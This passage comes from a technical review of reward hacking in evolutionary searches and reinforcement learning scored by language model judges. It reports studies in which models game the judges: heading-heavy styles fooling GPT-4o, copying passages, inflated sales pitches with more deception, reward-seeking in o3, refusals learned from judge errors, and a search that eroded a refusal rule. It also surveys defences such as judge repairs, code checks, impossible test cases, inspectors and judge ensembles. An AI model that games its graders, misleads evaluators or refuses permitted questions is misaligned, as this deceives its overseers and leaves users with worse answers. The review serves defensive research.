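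The second term is the transmission bias that also appears in the exact breeder's equation. It is usually nonzero in an evolutionary search, because the generator rewrites the parents, but it is zero for texts in reinforcement learning, because a given answer has the same headings whichever version of the model wrote it. Evidence from reinforcement learning about what selection favours should therefore carry over to evolutionary search better than evidence about how quickly an exploit appears.

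Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model was right. A run scored 12,800 answers, roughly a thousand times as many as MADE scores for one task. When the suggestions in training were correct at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change.

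The evaluator made no errors in this experiment. The habit of following the suggestion spread because it often coincided with a correct answer, and for a weak model it was probably the easiest way to find one. A search with a perfectly accurate judge could select for unwanted habits in the same way.

### A style that beat an answer key

The clearest measured case of a language model judge failing during training was accidental. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 GRPO runs, covering four models and four mixtures of training tasks. In one run, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o judged each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the correct one.

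After about 400 training steps, the share of HotpotQA answers that the judge marked correct jumped from about 30% to about 95%. On SimpleQA, another set of factual questions not used in training, the share jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

At the end of training, Su searched the model's answers to a sample of 150 questions from each set for the correct name or phrase. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of the answers, but only 16.0% contained the correct name or phrase. On SimpleQA, the figures were 31.3% and 6.7%. The judged scores in these samples are far below the 95% on the training curves, and Su does not explain the gap. Word matching can miss a correct paraphrase, but the untrained model's SimpleQA answers contained the correct words slightly more often (8.0%), so there is no sign that training taught the model more facts.

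The style had changed. Headings appeared in 59% of the model's HotpotQA answers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and an invented "Key context" section appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13%. When Su ran the judge five times on the same answers, 95 to 97% of them got the same mark every time, so the error was mostly bias rather than noise.

Su also asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models without changing their content, then judged them again. The untrained model's score rose from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA and from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA, while the exploiting model's HotpotQA score fell by four points. Su concludes that formatting affects the judge's scores. This is plausible, but a stronger model asked to reformat an answer might also correct it, and a more capable reformatter did produce larger gains. Counting the correct names after reformatting would have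 distinguished between the two explanations.

The exploit misled this judge even though it had been given the correct answer. Most judges in evolutionary searches have no answer key, so they should be easier to mislead. However, the exploit appeared in only one of the 16 runs. Four of those runs used only mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, so the failure rate was one in 12 among runs that included a language model judge. Each combination seems to have run only once, so we can't tell whether this model and dataset were unusually vulnerable or just unlucky. The same uncertainty applies to an evolutionary search that looks sound in a few trials.

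Su's group later switched to a judge with a five-line prompt and no randomness in its answers, and has not seen the problem since. This is encouraging, but with a base rate of one in 12, it doesn't prove that the new judge is harder to exploit.

### Copying, refusing and inventing

Other training runs used formulas that imitate a judge's criteria. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied systems that look up passages and answer questions from them. Some judges rate such answers without an answer key, partly by checking whether the passages support them. Nagori trained models with GRPO and a related method on word-matching measures of these criteria, which take little compute, so the training did not use the judges.

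The models learned to copy the passages. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the trained models averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the base model, counting only answers that a model stated itself. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). A judge of faithfulness would still rate the copied text highly, since a passage always supports itself. One such judge returned no score for 28 to 41% of answers from the models that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7% for the base model. In an evolutionary search, the program's default for a missing score would determine whether those candidates survive.

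The low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the models had lost knowledge. Nagori found that accuracy fell when copied text displaced the answer, but not when the model answered first and copied afterwards. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy, from 0.500 to 0.072, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a formula that favoured text with the surface features of legal writing. The answers grew until they reached the length limit and left no room for the line with the verdict, which accounts for the entire drop.

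Penalties against these exploits often produced others. In a controlled comparison by Nagori, a penalty for bad formatting raised the rate of verbatim copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 with a cleaning step alone. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that a checker found supported by the passages. A Kullback–Leibler penalty kept copying at the base model's level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. A penalty for copying made the model decline most questions. Keeping a model close to the base model, as the Kullback–Leibler penalty does, therefore gives limited protection, because the base model also writes refusals and vague sentences.

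Training against a judge can also lead a model to invent details. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), training against an uncorrected judge lowered the average reference score of clinical notes from 12.36 to 10.25 out of 18. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs, such as blood pressure, rose from 0.81% to 22.12%. These figures come from 1,600 notes per model but only one training run. They are consistent with the finding that reward models favour invented details. An evolutionary search could produce such details even more easily if the judge's criticism included requests for a more complete note.

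### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models on feedback from judges playing customers, voters and social media users. Although this was not evolution, its basic step resembles selection. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by gpt-4o-mini with different personalities, wrote down their thoughts about both pitches and chose one. Rejection fine-tuning then made the model more likely to write the pitches that the majority preferred. This method amounts to best-of-2 followed by training on the winners, and the sales task alone took about 20,000 judgments.

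A second version, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' written thoughts. It is the closest equivalent here to an evolutionary search that uses a judge's criticism.

The paper reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, but they come from different versions of the training.

| Llama-3.1-8B, sales task | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
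|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 2.28% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The sales figure is the trained model's share of wins minus 50%, in percentage points. The rise in deception from 2.28% to 2.60% is a relative increase of 14%, but if each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, it would amount to about three more misleading pitches. This task alone provides weak evidence of a trade-off between sales and honesty.

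The effects on social media posts are larger but inconsistent. With text feedback, disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% in posts by the other model, Qwen3-8B, but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in Llama's. Across both models and every kind of harm El and Zou measured, rates rose after training in nine of ten comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

They also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to people, who preferred the text-feedback model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. That is almost the same as the rate among simulated customers, so the judges accurately predicted what appeals to people. The score did not measure deception. A seller who evolved pitches against the same customers would have the same problem, and a more accurate model of customers would not solve it.

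Text feedback beat rejection fine-tuning only slightly on average, and the two had similar effects on harmful behaviour. But in MADE, passing on the criticism made a substantial difference. Predicting a reader's thoughts uses them less directly than rewriting a draft to meet an objection, so the text feedback result doesn't show that criticism is harmless in evolution.

### Comparisons on the same task

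*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-n, evolution and reinforcement learning using the same number of generated outputs for each. The researchers built 72 simulated sets of rules, each with a written scoring scheme and a hidden list of known loopholes. A model proposed plans to maximize the score, and a language model simulated the results. The prompts for these methods did not ask for loopholes. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, used a language model for crossover and mutation. A fourth method, iterated prompting, repeatedly asked the same model for new plans and showed it which earlier ones no longer counted.

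The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found. The last column averages the three sets in proportion to their size.

| Method | Based on real rules (32) | Synthetic (20) | Fictional (20) | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 56.1 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Iterated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 46.1 |

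Liu and colleagues emphasize the first column, where reinforcement learning has a clear lead. They argue that updating the weights lets a search keep exploring new areas after the rules close an earlier loophole. Over all 72 environments, however, reinforcement learning and evolution are almost level. Evolution also started nearly as quickly. Its first discoveries on the real rules covered 43.4% of the known loopholes, compared with 44.4% for reinforcement learning and 33.8% for best-of-n.

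On the real rules, a language model rated the feasibility of EvoPrompt's plans at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.8 for those from reinforcement learning. It rated the severity of EvoPrompt's plans higher, which Liu and colleagues attribute to invented institutional details. If so, evolution drifted towards dramatic, unworkable plans, as one might expect when nothing keeps the text realistic. But the same language model rated the plans and ran the simulation, so its biases may have affected both.

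In three of the environments, a Kullback–Leibler penalty hardly changed how many loopholes reinforcement learning found. The most effective defence was making the model's sampling less random, which reduced the share of loopholes found from 0.70 to 0.57.

These experiments measure how well a method finds gaps in written rules, which differs from misleading a judge about quality. They are still the closest available comparison, and they give no reason to think evolution is much safer than reinforcement learning.

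### Evolving the weights

A more optimistic claim concerns a different kind of evolution. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, evolved all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters. In each generation, their program makes 30 copies of a model, adds small random numbers εₙ to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies' answers. It converts the scores to Zₙ, the number of standard deviations above or below the generation's average, and computes

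new weights = old weights + α × average of (Zₙ × εₙ)

where α sets the size of the step. No copy survives as a winner. The model moves towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

Qiu and colleagues looked for side effects by rewarding a model only for short answers. The reward was the negative difference in length between the answer and the shortest correct one, and no judge checked the content. GRPO with a weak penalty or none sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without any penalty, and the researchers saw no such exploit in four runs at each of two settings.

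One hypothesis is that evolution strategies improve the average reward over many slightly different models. If an exploit works only at one precise setting of the weights, models with slightly different weights score badly and the average stays low. This hypothesis still lacks direct evidence.

A good objection to this hypothesis is that when the random changes are very small, the formula estimates the direction in which the average reward rises fastest, just as reinforcement learning does. Larger changes smooth out narrow peaks, but exploits need not be narrow. A model that has learned to put headings on every answer would probably keep doing so if its weights were changed slightly. One could test the hypothesis by randomly changing the weights of models that exploit the reward and models that don't, then comparing how fast their rewards fall.

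Even if evolution strategies resist some exploits, the reason would not apply to a search over texts. A program that keeps the highest-scoring story does not test whether slightly altered versions would score well too, so it can keep a fragile exploit for as long as the text stays the same.

### What remains after the run

Exploits found by a search over stories remain in those stories, so the next search can start with a clean population, whereas a trained model also applies them to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how far an error spreads when a language model judge supplies the training reward. When the judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question only, but errors that covered a whole category spread much further. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former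 states, and the trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind.

Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by manually changing only those twelve verdicts, which raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The model had not lost the information, since it got 94% of the capitals right when they blocked the response "I don't know". An evolved prompt with an instruction to avoid some category could have a similar effect, but a person can read and delete that instruction.

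Training might also make a model generally inclined to please graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect, so it may depend on the model or the training.

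Theoretical work offers one reason for such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards, over tricks suited to one kind of question. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis, that sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is rare at first.

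An evolutionary search on a single task lacks this variety and usually leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it can't create an inclination to please graders. But developers have already trained many of the available generators with reinforcement learning. Any grader-pleasing habits a generator learned in that training will appear in its first drafts, before the search has selected anything.

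## Changing the judge and what it sees

Developers who find that a search has exploited their judge usually try to repair the judge. They can rewrite its instructions, have it compare candidates instead of scoring them, remove part of what it reads, or subtract points for a feature it overrates. These repairs can help, but removing one bias sometimes strengthens another, and the tests developers usually run can't detect this.

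### Smaller questions and direct comparisons

A judge asked only "Is this a good report?" has to supply its own criteria, and it may give style too much weight. A rubric sets the criteria and their weights in advance. The checklist in MADE is a rubric with equal weights.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, starts from an earlier finding that judges using a rubric preferred a trained model's answers, while judges without one preferred the untrained model's. The trained model had gained mainly on criteria for completeness or the presence of a particular item. The earlier researchers blamed rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure. If no criterion forbids padding or contradictions, an answer can include every required item and still get worse.

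The paper's remedy is to group criteria that must hold together. Suppose a chart needs the right data, the right axes, a title, a legend and readable colours. Under MADE's formula, a chart with everything except the right data scores 0.8. If data and axes form one group and the other three criteria form another, each worth half, the same chart scores 0.5. Meeting only the easy criteria then raises the score less, but a half-finished chart also gets less credit, so the search has less to guide it.

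Comparing candidates in pairs mainly reduces noise. Late in a search, a judge may give every draft an 8 yet still be able to tell which of two is better. It also doesn't need to keep the same scale from one scoring to the next. But a judge that overrates confident language will still prefer the more confident draft in a comparison, so late in a search, less noise mostly speeds up selection for whatever the judge overrates. Showing each pair in both orders removes the effect of position but doubles the number of calls.

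### Hiding what a candidate says about itself

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-certification among the biases of language model judges, along with wordiness and flattery. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites researchers who saw models write long evaluations of their own answers, which fooled the judge, and who proposed extra criteria against such text.

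Deleting the text before the judge reads it, as ACES did with comments in code, is safer than telling the judge to ignore it, because the judge might not follow the instruction. This works well for programs, since removing a comment doesn't change what the code does, but the judge still sees flattering function names such as "robust_cached_sort".

In prose, the text that promotes a candidate to the judge is often part of its content. A program can delete a final section on how the answer meets every criterion, but a research proposal needs an explanation of why its idea is new. Another language model could rewrite the proposal in neutral language, but it might also correct mistakes or lose details, and the judge would then be scoring a different candidate.

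Developers can also hide information from the generator. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model can't see. A search that shows the generator the judge's criticism loses some of this protection, because the criticism reveals what the judge rewards.

### Six rounds of calibrating one judge

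Wahi tried to improve a judge of code quality by changing its prompt. In each round, the judge scored 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared the scores with reference labels. The paper's percentages correspond to the following numbers of exact matches.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
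| 3 | Upper limits on scores for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limits on scores for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric achieved nothing. The sixth round changed the order of the judge's output without changing the rubric. A language model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after the score can't influence it.

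Wahi concludes that a judge may ignore advice in a rubric but has to follow a fixed output order. That conclusion is reasonable, though the experiment was small. Each round ran once, and results vary by about one case between runs, so the differences among the first five rounds could be noise. The last round's gain of three cases over the best earlier result probably isn't noise, though judges from other model families might gain more or less.

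A more serious limitation is that only 15 of the 54 labels came from engineers. A model supplied the other 39, and its scores were, on average, within 0.3 points of the engineers'. Closer agreement with the labels may partly mean that the judge had become more like that model.

Wahi also found that a judge tuned to 80% agreement on 15 cases reached only 51.9% on all 54. If the 54 included those 15 and the judge still matched 12 of them, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Differences between the human labels and the model's may explain some of this gap, but one would also expect a gap after fitting a prompt to 15 cases.

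### A length penalty that moved the bias

The most direct way to correct a known bias is to subtract points for the feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a length penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO, using scores from the reward model Skywork-V2-8B:

training score = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

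They did four training runs at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). The table compares no penalty (λ = 0) with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

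The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, didn't change, so it may have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at using it in free-form answers. The runs without a penalty stayed at the original model's level on confidence and TriviaQA, so the reward training alone didn't cause the decline.

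Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Deleting a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" shortens the answer, which reduces the length penalty, and also raises the score from reward models, which already prefer answers without hedges.

Sycophancy can also vary with the length of an answer. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour such answers, although the trained model described above showed no significant change in sycophancy.

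### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the move

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers. They might measure how often the model picks the better answer, or whether its scores still rise with answer length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't reliably tell from any measurement of this kind whether a repair removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if they know the true quality of every answer in the set.

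The proof compares four language models that someone might optimize with the same repaired reward model. The original reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the repair drops length. In the audit set, the three features are unrelated. In the four models' own writing, they are related in different ways. After optimization, the repair changes the outcome by

change in confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

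change in quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

Here β is again the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty, and the covariances describe each model's writing before training. Dropping the reward for length raises quality if a model's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better.

| Length and confidence in the model's writing | Length and quality in the model's writing | Result of the repair |
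|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Longer is worse | Quality rises and confidence stays the same |
| Related | Longer is worse | Quality rises but confidence changes too |
| Related | Longer is better | Quality falls and confidence changes |
| Unrelated | Longer is better | Quality falls and confidence stays the same |

The audit set, the reward model and the repair are identical in all four rows, so every audit score is too. The audit lacks information about how the features occur together in the text that the optimizer will work on. The proof shows that a good audit score is compatible with all four outcomes, not that every audit gives the wrong answer.

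Lamparth and colleagues also found this problem in published corrections. One method adjusts rewards for length after the reward model has scored the answers. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. That correlation pooled answers to different prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference. An evolutionary search compares candidates for a single task, so the new preference would influence which candidates it selects.

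The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 found that optimized answers improved, but didn't report the effect on a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of optimized answers.

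They advise developers to optimize against the repaired reward model, using best-of-n or a short training run, and then examine the results. Developers should do this with at least two starting models from different families, and track correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Good results apply only to the features the developers measured.

### The same repair in an evolving population

Lande's equation gives a similar result for evolution. When selection on length stops, it no longer shifts the other traits that covary with length. If the careful drafts in a population are also the long ones, a length penalty will remove them.

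This covariance can change during a run. In the first generation, extra length may come mostly from padding, so a length penalty improves the drafts. After twenty generations, the padding may be gone and the longer drafts may be the ones that explain their evidence. The same penalty then lowers quality, even though the judge hasn't changed. Testing the penalty only at the start of the run can't rule this out.

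The advice therefore means running a short trial search. One can start two searches from the same population, one with the old judge and one with the repaired judge, and compare the survivors after the same number of generations. Repeating the trial with a late population and with another generator would show whether the result depends on the starting point. Length and format are easy to measure in every generation, while correctness takes more effort to check.

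One difficulty that Lamparth and colleagues describe, the scale of the rewards, matters less in evolutionary search. In reinforcement learning, doubling all the rewards makes training change the model more, even though the ranking of answers stays the same. A search that keeps the top half of its population uses only the ranking, so doubling the scores has no effect.

### Corrections inside a reward model

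People who can edit the reward model itself can also change how it computes scores. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last step, where the model multiplies its internal description of an answer by a list of weights to get a score. It finds the direction in that description that varies with a feature such as length, then reduces the weights along that direction. For a new dataset, it selects the features that most influence the scores, without needing to know which answers are better.

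This raised accuracy on three benchmarks of biased comparisons by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, averaged over five reward models. The largest gain was on pairs where style conflicts with human preference, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the same as random guessing.

Liu and colleagues also tested optimized answers, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. They trained two small models with GRPO, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers.

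| Model and reward | Quality (1 to 10) | Unnecessary wordiness | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because wordiness and sycophancy both fell while quality held up. But the comparison leaves out confidence and factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty. The quality ratings also came from another language model, so they would not reveal a bias that model shares with the edited reward model.

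*RewardExplainer* retrains the reward model instead. After finding suspected biases, the researchers rewrote only the worse answer in each training pair to include one of them, then trained the model to keep preferring the better answer. For RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so more than two thirds of the gain may have come from extra training alone.

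For a Skywork model, overall accuracy rose from 76.9% to 78.0%, while accuracy on the sycophancy part fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. Ordinary data lowered accuracy there slightly more, so the targeted examples probably didn't cause the fall. These main results all come from fixed benchmarks, which can't show what a search would do with the new model.

Someone who uses a commercial language model as a judge cannot make any of these edits, because the company controls the weights. They can change only the prompt, the input and the program around the judge.

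### Mechanical checks before selection

A program can reject some candidates before the judge reads them. Google Cloud recommends several such checks for AlphaEvolve:

- scan the code for functions that could inspect or alter its surroundings
- confirm that nothing outside the block under evolution has changed
- run the program twice on the same input and require the same output
- look into programs that finish within microseconds, because they have probably stored the answer

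The check for changes outside the evolving block would have stopped the cache policy that won by altering a part of the file marked off limits.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises giving invalid programs a score such as −10,000, so that the search ignores them. This is much safer than the default score of 3 that rewarded a judge with no rubric. The guide also advises calculating the total in code, not with the language model.

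The two guides give different advice on constraints. One recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four tests out of five, and gradual penalties even for hard limits, because graded scores indicate which failures are close to success. The other warns that AlphaEvolve may accept a penalty when breaking the rule raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it, and suggests a much larger penalty in that case. If an exploit is easy to identify, it seems better to reject it outright, since there is no reason to guide the search towards it.

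Code can check fewer things in a text than in a program, but it can count words and confirm that each quotation appears in its source. The quotation check would catch an invented quotation that a judge might reward.

Wahi ran four checks on every proposed change to a prompt. The checks limited the number of new examples and the number of edits, searched for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirmed that the prompt still produced output in the required format. A language model also reviewed each change, but it couldn't overrule a failed check.

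Over about fifty rounds, these checks and the later tests stopped 13 changes. Six of them had passed the checks and won the reviewer's approval but then lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer evidently couldn't tell from reading a change how it would perform. Another two broke the limit on examples only because the optimizer's instructions allowed three and the check allowed one. In a run with 100 test cases, no check stopped a change. The checks use almost no compute, while testing the cases used about 45 million tokens, so there is little reason to leave the checks out.

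Checking a prompt's text doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) searched over prompts for classifying the sentiment of short texts. The prompt contained a rule to decline to classify any text that mentioned a film or movie, which applied to 26% of the examples. Following the rule lowered the score, because the fitness function counted only correct classifications.

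When the search could edit the rule, the score ended about 10 points higher than when it couldn't, but performance on a measure that included the rule was about 17 points lower. Adding "do not edit" to the prompt didn't protect the rule. Making the rule impossible to edit preserved its wording, but the model's compliance still fell from 96.5% to 66.8% because the surrounding text had changed. These results come from three runs per setting with a coded fitness function. A judge with no criterion for the rule would presumably create the same incentive.

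### Test cases that no honest candidate can pass

Wahi got the idea of planting faulty cases on purpose from the faulty contract case that exposed agents with access to stored answers. Each planted case has a reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. If an agent passes, it has probably seen the answer, and the program stops to look for a leak. Nobody has to guess how the cheating works to use this method.

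The impossible case should stay out of the fitness score. Otherwise, a candidate that finds the leak earns an extra point and becomes more likely to reproduce. The method also misses cheating that doesn't use leaked answers. For example, an agent that fills its explanations with terms the judge rewards would fail the impossible case, just as an honest agent would. A cheating agent could also fail the case deliberately, although Wahi hasn't observed this.

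A related test can reveal a judge that rewards appearance, which a leak test cannot do. *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, mentions new benchmarks that test rubrics on adversarial answers to impossible tasks. Because these tasks have no solution, a high score for a supposed solution must come from something other than correctness, such as a confident tone.

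### An inspector that bars parents

Some exploits are easier to recognize than to define in advance. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* introduces Vesper, a search system in which a second language model agent reads each program after it is scored. If the agent decides that a program exploits the evaluator, the program can't become a parent.

The task was to place 26 circles in a square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. Code calculated the score. With the stronger generator, gpt-5.2-codex, the inspector rejected 7.8% of programs in one setting and 16.6% in another. It rejected none from the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini. Without the inspector, searches with the stronger model produced scores above ten billion, although the best real solutions score about 2.636.

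The paper states that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but the reported scores don't support this. The table gives the best valid score from two runs in each setting. The generator could consult the database, which is a record of earlier attempts.

| Generator | Database | With inspector | Without inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
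| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The inspector used part of a fixed token budget, so searches with it produced fewer programs. For searches without it, the researchers discarded scores above 3 at the end, and good solutions remained. A one-line check for impossible scores during the search might have worked at least as well as the inspector on this task.

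An inspector would be more useful where no such limit exists, as with an essay. It would also be less reliable there, because a language model that decides whether an essay is manipulative is another judge with its own biases. Exploits that it misses will survive and reproduce, so the search selects for them. Telling the generator why a candidate failed would speed this up. Wahi describes the same risk in a system that lets the optimizer revise a rejected change up to three times. The version that passes may be a real improvement, or it may only be more acceptable to the reviewer.

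### Changing the judge during the run

A judge that changes during the search gives exploits less time to spread. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning by leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step. In an evolutionary search, a candidate that leads only because of one badly worded criterion would lose that lead whenever the criterion was left out.

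Scoring on random parts of a rubric gives only limited protection. With equal weights, the expected score equals the score on the whole rubric, so the exploit still has an advantage on average. A bias that affects every criterion, such as a preference for technical vocabulary, remains whichever criteria are used. Parents and offspring also have to be scored on the same criteria in each generation, or a candidate might win just because its criteria were easier.

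A person can also correct the judge when an exploit appears. The main danger is that scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. If the program keeps the old scores, a draft that the uncorrected judge overrated can keep its place over better drafts, just as a draft with a lucky score can.

Acharya and colleagues illustrate why programs keep old scores. In their search, a prompt keeps its first score while it survives, so the best recorded score can never fall. Rescoring every prompt could eliminate a good one by bad luck. By their bound, a search with four survivors and three new versions of each needs at least 145 fresh examples to keep the chance below 5% that one step loses more than 20 points of true accuracy. The guarantee holds only if all the scores come from the same evaluator. Once the judge changes, the program has to score the survivors again, even though this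 adds noise and requires more evaluator calls.

Rescoring with a stricter judge may not remove an exploit that has already spread to the whole population. If every draft contains the same flattering phrase, the judge lowers every score equally and the ranking doesn't change. The stricter judge helps only once a variation drops the phrase and scores higher as a result. Returning to a population from before the exploit may be faster.

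The score curve also becomes hard to interpret each time the judge changes, because a sudden drop can come from a stricter judge or from worse candidates. Scoring the same texts with both versions of the judge separates the two causes. Those texts should include recent survivors, because the versions may disagree only on later drafts.

Each correction can also create the next problem. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a repair may move a bias, which the next round of repairs then targets. Someone who penalizes length to curb long answers, then rewards hedging to curb overconfidence, may end up with long answers again. Keeping examples of every past exploit and scoring them with each new version of the judge would at least reveal when an old exploit has started to work again.

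## Judge ensembles

An exploit that works on one judge may fail on another, so a search can have several judges score each candidate and combine the scores into one fitness value. This helps against errors that only some of the judges make, but language models from different companies make many of the same errors.

### Combining the scores

The usual ways to combine judges' scores are the mean, the median, the minimum, a majority vote, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five judges score three drafts from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counts as a vote for the draft. The penalty is the standard deviation of a draft's five scores.

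| Draft | True quality | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Votes | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Fools one judge | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 10 | 5.2 | 4 | 4 | 1 of 5 | 2.8 |
| Strong, but one judge dislikes it | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6.0 | 7 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the exploit above the plain draft because six undeserved points from one judge raise the average by 1.2. The other rules all reject the exploit, but only the median also ranks the strong draft above the plain one. The minimum and the penalty put those two honest drafts in the wrong order, and a majority vote passes both without ranking them.

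The median also makes exploits harder to build up gradually. Fooling one or two judges out of five gains a candidate little, whereas under the mean each additional judge it fools raises its score.

However, the scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 could also belong to a draft with an invented quotation that only the fifth judge could check. In that case the low score is correct, and the median ignores it. No rule that uses only the scores can distinguish these two cases.

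For yes-or-no verdicts, taking the minimum means accepting an answer only if every judge approves it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for database code, where accepting a bad answer may be worse than rejecting a good one. With numerical scores, the minimum works only if the judges use the scale in the same way. If one judge always scores two points lower than the rest, it supplies nearly every minimum, and the other judges have almost no effect on the search.

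### What averaging leaves behind

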